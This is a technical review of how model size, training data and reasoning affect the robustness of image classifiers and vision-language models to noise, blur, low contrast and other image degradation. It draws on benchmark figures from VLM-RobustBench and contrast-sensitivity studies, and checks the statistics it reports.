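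Training data made the largest difference between models. On average over the 17 sets, ResNet-18 scored 52%, ResNet-50 56% and ResNet-152 58%, all trained on ImageNet alone. A close variant of ResNet-50 trained on 14 million images scored 65%, and a ResNet-50 trained on 940 million scored 68%. Going from 18 layers to 152 added 6 points, about half of what training on 940 million images added to ResNet-50. These are raw accuracies, so part of each gain probably reflects better recognition in general.

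How developers altered training images also mattered. SimCLR models, which learn without labels, did unusually well on noisy and low-contrast images. Geirhos and colleagues traced this to the colour distortion, blurring and cropping used in training, because ordinary classifiers trained with the same alterations did just as well. Training against adversarial attacks did not help in the same way. Across five versions of ResNet-50, average accuracy was 55% without adversarial training and 50% with the strongest.

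The more accurate models did not make more human-like mistakes on noisy and low-contrast pictures. A person would therefore have trouble guessing which faint photographs a model will get wrong, even if its overall accuracy matches their own.

On 20 September, Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported on a study led by the neuroscientist Biyu He in which none of more than 200 networks fully matched the human pattern of recognition. People did better than the networks whenever the outline was the only clue. The study used silhouettes and isolated textures to test shape, and did not test noise.

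### CLIP and the step to vision-language models

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, connects this research to vision-language models. OpenAI trained its image encoder and text encoder on pairs of images and captions to produce similar vectors for a matching pair. CLIP can then classify a picture by comparing the picture's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a toucan", without training on ImageNet's categories. Some vision-language models, such as LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder.

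*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports that CLIP and similar models lie on a different line from ordinary classifiers, with positive effective robustness. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, much of this advantage disappears when developers adapt CLIP to ImageNet, leaving its effective robustness similar to that of the best earlier ImageNet models. Adapting a model to one set of images can therefore raise its score on that set but make it less robust on others.

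CLIP's advantage may not extend to simulated damage. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Wang, Jia and colleagues found that CLIP was less robust than classifiers trained on ImageNet, especially to synthetic changes and adversarial attacks.

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) made the broadest comparison in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, testing 84 CLIP models against 127 ImageNet classifiers. They divided ordinary photographs by ten factors, such as an object's size, colour and pose. For a given overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better on six factors and worse on two, pose and partly hidden objects. A separate test, without the ImageNet classifiers, used fog, camera flash and four kinds of blur, but not noise or reduced contrast.

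Larger CLIP models did better in that test, but the gain was about the same as their gain in general accuracy. Moving from the ViT-B/16 encoder to the larger ViT-L/14, both trained on the same two billion image-caption pairs, raised accuracy at the highest severity from 34% to 42%. Average accuracy on seven other sets of images rose just as much, from 64% to 72%. Better training data could outweigh size. A ViT-B/16 trained on a filtered collection scored 40% at the highest severity, while a ViT-L/14 trained on a smaller, unfiltered collection scored 38%.

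Tu and colleagues also tested LLaVA, which joins an unchanged CLIP encoder to a language model. The models had to name objects in computer-generated pictures with unusual textures, choosing from four options. When the wrong options were ones that an older classifier, ResNet-50, tended to confuse with the right answer, CLIP scored 95% and the best LLaVA version with the same encoder scored 91%. When the wrong options were ones that CLIP itself confused with the right answer, CLIP scored 13% and LLaVA 42%. The second test put CLIP at a disadvantage by design, but together the results show that adding a language model can raise or lower accuracy. An encoder's robustness score is therefore not a reliable substitute for testing the whole system.

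Comparisons of vision-language models also need to account for clean accuracy, because of how the robustness measures work. It is a reasonable hypothesis that training data can matter more than size for these models too, but these experiments did not test it. Tu and colleagues also tested two other vision-language models, BLIP and BLIP-2, on fog, flash and blur. BLIP scored 27% and BLIP-2 scored 37%, against 34% and 46% for two CLIP models that were also more accurate in general. None of these models, including LLaVA, was tested on images with added noise or reduced contrast, and the comparisons with people did not involve reading print.

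These experiments also leave open whether clean accuracy predicts accuracy on degraded images as closely for vision-language models as for image classifiers. Any such relationship would be harder to interpret, because it helps to know which kinds of degradation the training data included. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that CLIP's 400 million training images included many low-contrast pictures, and outsiders usually know even less about the training data of commercial models.

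## Model size in vision-language models

Larger image classifiers usually made fewer mistakes on degraded pictures, though often only because they made fewer mistakes on all pictures. For vision-language models, the most detailed evidence on size comes from Saxena and colleagues, whose benchmark covers two or three sizes in each of three model families.

### What a size comparison has to hold fixed

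To isolate the effect of size, a test should compare models from the same family and generation, because models from different developers also differ in training data, vision encoder and limits on image size. Each model should receive the same questions, degraded images, instructions and image resolution.

The models should also store their parameters at the same numerical precision. People often quantise a model, rounding each parameter to 4 bits, say, instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The rounding can change some answers.

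Larger models in a family do not always have larger vision encoders. When the encoder stays the same size, as in Qianfan-VL, the extra parameters can help only by making better use of similar vectors from the encoder.

Mixture-of-experts models raise a further problem because they have two sizes, their total and active parameter counts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Memory use depends mostly on the total count, while computation per token depends mostly on the active count.

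Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. It takes far more memory than the dense Qwen3-VL-4B but uses fewer parameters per token. It is therefore the largest of the three main Qwen models in the benchmark by total parameters and the smallest by active parameters.

### What VLM-RobustBench tested

The benchmark has 49 kinds of image change. Of these, 42 have three levels of severity and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, have a single setting, for a total of 133 settings. The questions are a fifth of MMBench (869 of 4,329) and a fifth of MMMU-Pro (532 of 2,658). MMBench depends much more on the pictures, since removing them lowered the models' scores by an average of 47 points, compared with 12 on MMMU-Pro.

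The main comparison in the first version of the paper covers nine open-weight models: Qwen3-VL at 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, InternVL3.5 at 4, 8 and 14 billion, Molmo2 at 4 and 8 billion, and Gemma 3 at 12 billion. Every model was given the same altered images and had to answer with a single letter. A separate comparison included two more Qwen models, which reason at length before answering.

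Some of the 133 settings fall outside the sense of degraded input used here. Some cover part of the picture or print text over it, and mirroring the picture can change the correct answer to a question about left and right. Averages over all the settings therefore measure slightly more than tolerance of noise, blur and poor light.

The version that Saxena and colleagues prepared for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini. The main figures hardly changed. Mild glass blur still lowered MMBench accuracy by about 8 points on average, and the largest drops reached 34 points. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the weakness also appears in "very large models". Scale has therefore not removed the weakness, but it may reduce it, and only comparisons within a model family can test that.

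### The size ladders on MMBench

The table gives accuracy in percent and the drop in percentage points, averaged over all 133 settings. The degraded accuracies and drops are calculated from the mean RCE and visual gain that Saxena and colleagues report for each model. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Degraded accuracy | Drop | mCE | Mean RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
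| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 86.5 | 1.9 | 77.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 87.7 | 2.5 | 70.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 89.0 | 1.7 | 62.9 | 3.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 82.8 | 3.5 | 98.3 | 7.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 85.8 | 3.3 | 81.2 | 6.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 83.9 | 2.7 | 92.0 | 6.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 86.1 | 2.4 | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 86.3 | 2.1 | 78.2 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 82.5 | 2.8 | 100.0 | 6.4 |

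In the Qwen family, mCE improves with model size, from 77.5 to 70.8 to 62.9. But the 8-billion-parameter model loses more accuracy on degraded images than the 4-billion one, and its mean RCE is the worst of the three. It still answers more questions correctly on degraded images, but only because its accuracy on clean images is higher to begin with.

For the InternVL models, the two metrics differ in the opposite way. Mean RCE improves with each increase in size, but mCE is best at 8 billion parameters and worsens at 14 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model made more mistakes on clean images than the 8-billion-parameter model, and its smaller drop in performance on corrupted images did not make up for that.

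Most of the variation in mCE reflects clean accuracy. On clean images, Qwen3-VL-30B makes 63% as many errors as Gemma, the reference model, and its mCE is also 63%. For InternVL3.5-14B, the two figures are 91% and 92%.

### Testing the claim about parameter count

Saxena and colleagues write that "robustness is not a function of parameter count," and their figures support this across families. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B beats both InternVL3.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B on every measure in the table. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, the average drop ranges from 1.9 points for Qwen to 3.5 for InternVL, a gap about twice the largest difference within any one family.

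The claim is too strong within families, because the largest model has a lower mCE and a lower mean RCE than the smallest in all three families that have more than one size. The improvement is small and uneven. Qwen3-VL-30B's average drop is 0.8 points less than Qwen3-VL-8B's, or about seven questions out of 869, and the paper gives no margins of error. On MMBench, extra parameters seem to help slightly within a family, but the choice of family seems to matter more.

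The researchers also fitted a line for each family to show how the average drop changes with each tenfold increase in parameters. A negative slope means that larger models have smaller drops.

| Family | Slope on MMBench | Slope on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | −0.38 | +2.95 |
| InternVL3.5 | −1.44 | −0.94 |
| Molmo2 | −1.00 | −1.66 |

Five of the six slopes favour larger models, which appears to conflict with the paper's claim. However, each line is fitted to only two or three models, and Molmo2's lines fit perfectly because each has only two points.

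The Qwen slopes also depend on whether one counts the mixture-of-experts model's total or active parameters. The published values match a calculation using its total of 30 billion. Using its 3 billion active parameters instead reverses both signs, giving slopes of about +2.0 on MMBench and −2.3 on MMMU-Pro. One therefore can't tell from the Qwen models whether size helps without first deciding which count matters.

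### The largest Qwen on MMMU-Pro

On the harder questions of MMMU-Pro, the Qwen family looks less robust as it grows.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Degraded accuracy | Visual gain | mCE | Mean RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5 | 32.0 | 7.1 | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.2 | 34.7 | 11.4 | 95.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.7 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 89.0 | 12.1 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 37.3 | 35.9 | 12.3 | 93.1 | 11.6 |
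| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.0 | 38.7 | 14.2 | 89.1 | 16.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.0 | 41.2 | 15.1 | 85.0 | 5.2 |
| Molmo2-4B | 31.8 | 31.2 | 12.0 | 100.0 | 4.9 |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2 | 31.1 | 7.4 | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 10.8 | 101.1 | 24.2 |

Without images, all three Qwen models score about 24%. Clean images add 7 points for the smallest model and 17 for the largest, Qwen3-VL-30B. Degrading the images removes an average of 12% of the largest model's gain, the biggest share of the three. But the degraded images still add about 15 points to its score, twice as much as for the smallest model. Qwen3-VL-30B is therefore the best choice of the three for someone who wants correct answers, even though it has the worst mean RCE in its family.

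The InternVL results don't repeat this pattern. Mean RCE gets worse from 4 to 8 billion parameters and then improves sharply at 14 billion, while mCE improves at every step. The larger Molmo2 model has a lower mean RCE, but it also gains less from the images in the first place, and its accuracy is no better.

These figures may be based on fewer questions than the 532 in the sample. On 532 questions, 167 correct answers would give 31.4% and 168 would give 31.6%, so no model could score the reported 31.5%. All nine clean accuracies are consistent with a total of 324 questions. If that is the real number, one percentage point is about three questions, and small differences between sizes are even less reliable.

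### Noise, darkness and low contrast

Noise, poor light and faint print resemble the receipt problem more closely than most of the 133 settings do. The next table gives mCE on MMBench for four groups of image changes. "Colour and tone" includes changes in saturation and hue as well as brightness and contrast. "Resolution" includes enlarging, shrinking and sharpening the image, and two effects that alter its colours.

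| Model | Noise | Colour and tone | Blur | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 69.1 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.4 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.7 | 64.8 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 93.6 | 96.7 | 101.2 | 99.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.7 | 77.7 | 81.1 | 82.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.0 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 92.2 |
| Molmo2-4B | 72.9 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 79.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | 70.1 | 77.8 | 79.5 | 81.9 |

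Each figure is relative to Gemma-3-12B, which is unusually weak on noise. Strong shot noise lowered its accuracy by 12.9 points, compared with averages of 5.1 for the Qwen models, 5.6 for Molmo2 and 12.4 for InternVL. The values in the noise column, which are the lowest in almost every row, therefore don't show that the models handle noise better than blur.

Model family mattered more than size in that test. Under mild shot noise, the three InternVL models lost 3.2, 3.4 and 3.3 points, from smallest to largest. Under strong shot noise, the smaller two lost 12.7 and 13.7 points, and the largest lost about 10.8, inferred from the family average. Qwen3-VL-4B lost less than 7 points under the same noise, though it has less than a third as many parameters as InternVL3.5-14B.

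Mild Gaussian noise did no measurable harm, and average accuracy on MMBench rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points. However, the Gaussian and shot noise differ greatly in strength. If the benchmark's shot-noise setting is the constant c in the usual formula, its strongest level adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 to a mid-grey pixel, more than three times that of the strongest Gaussian level.

For darkness, the clearest figures by size are the shares of questions on which a model's answer went from right to wrong after the image was darkened to a tenth of its brightness:

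| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2.7% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Molmo2 | 3.9% | no middle size | 3.8% |

The largest model in each family did slightly better than the smallest, but the difference in the Qwen family is about two questions. Gemma changed 6.6% of answers from right to wrong, more than any of these models. The paper's separate figures for the drop in accuracy are harder to use, because it reports an average drop of 4.0 points for the Qwen family under strong darkening, which is impossible if only about 3% of the family's answers went from right to wrong.

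Saxena and colleagues don't report each model's drop for reduced contrast, but they list the five changes that harm each model most. At the strongest level, which cuts contrast to a tenth, reduced contrast isn't among those five for any of the nine models on MMBench. Its drop was therefore at most 5.7 points for Qwen3-VL-30B and 12.7 for InternVL3.5-4B. These limits are too loose to show whether larger models handle low-contrast images better.

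The researchers also darkened images without adding the noise that comes with weak light, so a photograph taken in a dim kitchen may be harder for the models than the test images were.

### Blur and resampling

The size advantage is least reliable for changes that move or smear detail. Mild glass blur lowered the Qwen models' MMBench scores by 7.0, 8.2 and 5.6 points, from smallest to largest. The InternVL models lost 10.7, 9.3 and 9.5 points, and the Molmo2 models lost 7.4 and 6.3. The largest model in each family lost fewer points than the smallest, but every model lost at least 5 points to a change that looks minor to a person.

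Enlarging the image did the most damage. At the strongest level, a sixfold enlargement, every model's accuracy on MMBench fell by between 26 and 34 points, and the order of the Qwen models changed:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after sixfold enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 61.3% |

The smallest model gave the most correct answers, although the differences are modest. It is also unclear which everyday fault this test represents. Shrinking images to 15% of their size lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 4.9 points on average, so the 28.7-point drop from enlarging them seems odd. One possible explanation is that the software crops the enlarged images, but the paper doesn't describe that step.

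Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving towards the scene during the exposure, also narrowed the gap between model sizes on MMMU-Pro. Strong zoom blur lowered the largest Qwen model's accuracy by 13.9 points and the smallest's by 6.5, cutting the larger model's lead from 9.2 points on clean images to 1.8. The larger model read clean images much better, but strong blur made most of what it had been reading illegible.

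JPEG compression had almost no effect on scores at any model size. Even at the strongest compression level, the InternVL models lost only 0.6 points on average, and the Qwen models lost less. For questions like those in MMBench, compression alone gives a buyer little reason to pay for a larger model. It could matter more for reading small print, because compression damages fine detail first.

### Does thinking longer make up for a bad image?

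A small model can also spend more computation on each question. Saxena and colleagues tested this with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models in three setups. In direct mode, the model answers with only a letter. In chain-of-thought mode, the researchers prompt the same model to reason step by step before it answers. The third setup uses the separate "Thinking" models, which Alibaba trained to write out longer reasoning.

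| Model and mode | MMBench clean | MMBench drop | MMMU-Pro clean | MMMU-Pro drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 88.4 | 1.9 | 31.5 | −0.5 |
| 4B, chain of thought | 86.9 | 2.5 | 32.1 | 1.3 |
| 4B, Thinking | 89.3 | 1.8 | 43.5 | 2.5 |
| 8B, direct | 90.2 | 2.5 | 35.2 | 0.5 |
| 8B, chain of thought | 89.6 | 3.2 | 42.0 | 3.1 |
| 8B, Thinking | 91.1 | 3.0 | 50.0 | 3.8 |

The Thinking models answered many more MMMU-Pro questions correctly than the direct models, and on average they kept most of that advantage when the images were altered. The 4-billion-parameter Thinking model averaged 41.0% on altered images, compared with 32.0% for the direct model of the same size and 34.7% for the direct 8-billion-parameter model. On MMBench, where most questions need less reasoning, thinking added only about one percentage point for the smaller model and less for the larger.

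Under the worst image changes, the Thinking models lost all or nearly all of their advantage over the direct versions. Enlarging the images threefold cut the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model's MMMU-Pro score from 43.5% to 24.4%, slightly below the direct version's 26.3% on the same images. Enlarging them sixfold cut the 8-billion-parameter Thinking model's score from 50.0% to 26.9%, barely above the direct version's. These scores are close to what the direct models achieve with no image. Longer reasoning helps when a model can read the image, but it did not recover information that the model had failed to read.

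The paper also reports that drops of more than 10 points made up 13.2% of the Thinking models' results on MMMU-Pro and none of the results for the two direct models of the same sizes. This comparison makes thinking look riskier than it is, because the direct 4-billion-parameter model gained only 7.1 points from the images and so could hardly lose more than 10.

The paper's most consistent result about size is also in this table. In all three modes and on both benchmarks, the 8-billion Qwen had a larger average drop than the 4-billion one but higher accuracy on the altered images. A tester who compared these two models only by their drop would therefore choose the one that was less accurate on altered images in all six comparisons. The comparisons reuse the same questions, so they are not independent evidence, and the third Qwen model breaks the pattern on MMBench.

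The comparison of modes isn't perfectly controlled. The Thinking models could generate up to 8,192 tokens, four times the limit for the others, and their output was partly random, while the other models always produced their most probable answer.

### Image captions with noise

In *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025) asked eight models to describe photographs rather than answer multiple-choice questions, and compared the descriptions with captions written by people. One measure, BLEU-1, counts how many of the model's words appear in the human captions. Another uses a neural network to estimate how close the two texts are in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match.

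On 1,000 clean photographs from the Flickr30k collection, BLIP-2 scored highest on BLEU-1, at 0.68, compared with 0.55 and 0.57 for two versions of the larger LLaVA. LLaVA scored highest on meaning, at 0.67, with BLIP-2 at 0.65. On NoCaps, a newer collection with longer human captions, the compact SmolVLM2 narrowly beat LLaVA on BLEU-1, and LLaVA again led on meaning. The researchers suggest that smaller models tend to write short, plain captions like those in Flickr30k. If so, their advantage on that collection comes from style, and a longer caption could lose points for adding a correct detail.

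The paper concludes that larger models don't always score better, but that evidence comes from clean images. Its table of results on degraded images lists only one model for each combination of damage and severity, so the results can't show whether size helps with noise. For Gaussian noise, the meaning scores are 0.43 for SmolVLM at the low level, 0.50 for SmolVLM2 at the medium level and 0.47 for BLIP-2 at the high level. Strong noise appears less harmful than mild noise because a different model was tested at each level. The paper is also unclear about the size of its largest model, LLaVA, which the text describes as having 3 billion parameters and the tables label 34b.

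### Compressed models under blur

Small models matter most on phones and other devices with little memory, where the alternative is often a larger, quantised model. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared SmolVLM2-500M, which has half a billion parameters at 16-bit precision, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has about fifteen times as many parameters, quantised to 4 bits. On 2,000 clean questions about photographs, the larger model scored 55.6% and the smaller one 47.8%.

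For the robustness test, Erol chose 100 images on which both models had answered correctly and applied a moderate Gaussian blur. Each model then got 97 right, and they failed on different images. A drop of 3 in 100 is too small for a firm comparison, because the 95% confidence interval for each model's drop runs from 0 to 7 points. The two models might differ noticeably on a larger set.

Size wasn't the only difference between them, as the paper stresses. They also differ in precision and design. To separate these factors, Erol ran two more models on the same 100 images:

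| Model | Precision | Clean | Blurred | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16-bit | 100% | 97% | 3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16-bit | 81% | 77% | 4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16-bit | 97% | 97% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4-bit | 100% | 97% | 3 points |

Erol takes the last two rows as a sign that quantisation makes the model more sensitive to blur, but the way the images were selected could produce the same result. The 4-bit model had answered every chosen question correctly, so its score could only stay level or fall. The 16-bit version started with three wrong answers, so its score could also rise. Both models scored 97% on the blurred images.

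The two Qwen models at 16-bit precision are a better test of size. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 4 points and the 7-billion model lost none, which is consistent with size helping within a family. But the choice of images favours the larger model here too, because the test includes only images that the 4-bit version of the 7-billion model had already answered correctly. The half-billion SmolVLM2 lost less than the 3-billion Qwen, but only by a single image.

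## Low contrast and the faintest pattern a model can detect

Saxena and colleagues never cut the contrast of their test images below a tenth of the original, so their results don't show how faint an image can get before a model detects nothing in it. Vision scientists measure this limit in people as the contrast threshold, the lowest contrast at which someone detects a pattern at a fixed rate, usually half the time. Two research groups adapted the idea to vision-language models in 2025.

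### The contrast threshold in people

In a simple version of the test, a person looks at a faint striped or textured pattern on a screen and says whether they can see it. The experimenter repeats this many times at several contrasts. The share of yes answers rises with contrast along an S-shaped curve called the psychometric function, and the threshold is the contrast at which the curve crosses 50%. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so someone who can see fainter patterns has a higher sensitivity.

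A common formula for the curve is the Weibull function, P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β), where c is the contrast, α sets the curve's position and β its steepness. With α = 0.05 and β = 2, a person detects 15% of patterns at a contrast of 0.02, 47% at 0.04 and 76% at 0.06. The curve reaches 50% at 0.05 × √(ln 2), or 0.042, so the threshold is 4.2% and the sensitivity is 1/0.042, or 24.

Eye specialists often report sensitivity as a base-10 logarithm. As *The Perceptual Cost of Passthrough* (2026) explains, a threshold of 1% means a sensitivity of 100 and a logarithm of 2.0. On the Pelli-Robson chart, an eye test with letters that get fainter, a score below 1.5 (a threshold above about 3.2%) indicates visual impairment.

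The threshold also depends on how fine the pattern is. Spatial frequency measures fineness as the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of the visual field. People are most sensitive at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree and need more contrast for coarser or finer patterns. The contrast sensitivity function plots sensitivity against spatial frequency.

### Contrast sensitivity in eight open models

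*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of this test on eight open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. The images were 256 × 256 pixels of random noise, filtered to keep only detail of roughly one size. The researchers used 160 contrast levels from 0 to 0.8 and asked, in 25 wordings, whether there was a pattern in the image. With ten images for each combination, every model gave 40,000 answers at each spatial frequency. The researchers fitted a Weibull curve to the share of yes answers and took the contrast at its 50% point as the threshold.

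A model has no viewing distance, so the researchers had to assume one. They treated 64 pixels as one degree of visual angle, which puts the human peak at patterns that repeat every 11 to 16 pixels. Choosing 32 pixels instead would have shifted each model's curve to half the spatial frequency without moving the human curve. The similarity between the two curves therefore depends partly on this choice.

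The researchers compared the curves in two ways. Correlation measures how closely the shapes match, with 1 as a perfect match. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures how far apart the sensitivities are, so a lower value means a closer match.

| Model | Correlation with human curve | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
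| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| Magma-8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |

No model matched the human curve in both shape and scale. The two models with the most human-like shapes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2.5-8B, tied for the largest error. Correlation, the measure of shape, ignores scale, so a model with a tenth of human sensitivity at every frequency would have a correlation of 1.

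The smaller Qwen model matches the human shape much better than the larger one, but in InternVL2.5 the larger model matches it better. The newer InternVL3-8B is less human-like in shape than InternVL2.5-8B (0.37 against 0.84) but slightly closer in scale. The smaller InternVL models are a poor test of the effect of generation because they also differ in size (4 billion and 2 billion parameters).

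Neither measure shows which model can see fainter patterns. A model far more sensitive than people would also have a large RMSE. The researchers say they did not intend the comparison as a ranking, and it gives a buyer no reason to prefer the 3-billion-parameter Qwen for reading faded receipts.

Higher sensitivity isn't always an advantage. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also had InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B classify ordinary photographs that had been altered at one spatial frequency at a time. One test added noise at that frequency, and the other filtered out the detail there. In both tests, each model's accuracy fell most at the frequencies where it was most sensitive. In the filtering test, the more sensitive of the two models also lost more accuracy. A model that picks up faint detail of a certain size may also pick up noise of that size.

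### How much depends on the wording

The results varied considerably across the 25 wordings. The InternVL2.5 models changed their answers most from one wording to another, and LLaVA-1.5 was among the most consistent. But some of the wordings differ in meaning. Because the images are filtered noise, a model could reasonably answer yes to "Is there a noise on the image?" and no to "Is there a motif on the image?"

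The group's earlier conference abstract, *Contrast Sensitivity Function of Multimodal Vision-Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the comparison with humans can depend on how the wordings are averaged. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the curve averaged over all wordings had a correlation of 0.85 with the human curve, but the average of the correlations for each wording was −0.24. For LLaVA-1.5, the two figures were 0.70 and −0.24.

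The abstract's RMSE figures are also inconsistent. Qwen's averaged curve has an RMSE of 97.6 against the human curve, but its 25 separate curves have an average RMSE of only 45.7. With ordinary averaging, the RMSE of the averaged curve can't be higher than the average RMSE of the separate curves. The same contradiction appears for two of the other three models, so the two sets of figures probably come from different calculations. LLaVA's RMSE also differs between the abstract (50) and the full study (110), which used a different formula for the psychometric curve.

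### A small model that nearly always noticed

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, measured how much an image has to change before a model detects the change. In their first experiment, they made 50 altered versions of each of 50 photographs, with contrast generally falling from level 1 to level 50. They showed 16 open models each original alongside an altered version and asked whether there was any noticeable difference in contrast.

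Qwen2.5-VL-3B output "yes" far more often than any other model, averaging 0.887 over six ranges of severity. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions averaged only 0.064 and 0.082. Four other small models (SmolVLM-256M, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B) were at or near zero. In the InternVL2.5 family, the 38-billion-parameter model averaged 0.366, higher than the 8-billion (0.342) and 78-billion (0.234) models. Chen and colleagues concluded that sensitivity does not necessarily follow model size.

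Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score looks less impressive at the mildest levels. It reported a difference in 75% of pairs at levels 1 to 5, while people first noticed one in these photographs at about level 5.8 on average. The model may detect fainter differences than people can, or it may be biased toward answering yes.

### Separating detection from a habit of saying yes

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two explanations. It needs the hit rate H, the share of yes answers when there is something to detect, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of yes answers when there isn't. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asks models whether two photographs show the same animal, gives the two formulas:

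Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the probit function, the same bell-curve conversion that Miller and colleagues applied to accuracies. It converts 50% to 0 and 84% to about 1. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell the two cases apart. The criterion measures bias, and a negative value means the model leans towards answering yes.

Suppose one model answers "yes" to 90% of patterned images and 80% of blank ones, and another answers "yes" to 60% and 5%. If a tester counts only the "yes" answers to patterned images, the first model scores 30 points higher. But the second model is better at distinguishing patterned images from blank ones, with a d′ of 1.9 compared with 0.4 for the first.

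Chen and colleagues tried to exclude unreliable answers by requiring each model to explain its answer and rejecting any yes that the explanation contradicted. This removes incoherent answers, but a model that always answered yes and made up a matching difference would pass. They describe no trials with two identical images, so their study does not measure the false-alarm rate directly.

The pairs at levels 1 to 5 are a rough substitute, because people mostly couldn't tell them apart. In the table, a yes to those pairs counts as a false alarm and a yes at any higher level counts as a hit. The d′ values are calculated from Chen and colleagues' figures, with a small standard correction that keeps d′ finite when a rate is zero.

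| Model | Yes at levels 1–5 | Yes at levels 6–50 | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 75.2% | 92.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 8.5% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0% | 10.9% | 1.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 26.8% | 36.2% | 0.3 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 30.4% | 39.1% | 0.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 10.4% | 27.3% | 0.6 |

By this calculation, the smallest Qwen model moves from first in its family to last. It answers yes most often but separates small changes from large ones least well. The values for the two larger Qwen models are uncertain because they never answered yes at the mild levels. Even if the 7-billion-parameter model's true false-alarm rate were 1%, though, its d′ would be about 1.0. The largest InternVL model moves from last in its family to first.

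This is weaker evidence than a proper control would give, because the mild pairs did differ slightly and some of the 3-billion-parameter model's "false alarms" may have been real detections. Still, the 0.887 is not good evidence that a small model detects contrast better than larger ones.

The contrast sensitivity study also doesn't report how often each model saw a pattern in blank images, although its contrast levels start at 0 and so include them. Its Weibull formula assumes that this never happens. A common remedy is to add a guess rate γ, which gives P(c) = γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)).

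A tendency to answer yes can nearly double a model's measured sensitivity. A model with α = 0.10 and β = 2 truly detects half the patterns at a contrast of 0.083, which gives a sensitivity of 12. If it also says yes to 40% of the images in which it detects no pattern, its yes answers reach 50% at a contrast of only 0.043, and the tester would report a sensitivity of 23. A model biased toward answering no would get a figure that is too low.

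Changing the wording could move a model's threshold in the same way without changing what it can see. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined language models' judgements of texts. Changes meant to influence the models' bias shifted the criterion in all 14 usable comparisons, but reliably shifted d′ in only three. The experiment didn't involve images, so it makes this explanation of the contrast results plausible but doesn't confirm it.

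Strong biases also persist in recent commercial models. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 called 87% of all portraits AI-made, with a criterion of −1.10. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, was biased toward calling portraits real, with a criterion of +1.45. Most human age groups had criteria close to 0.

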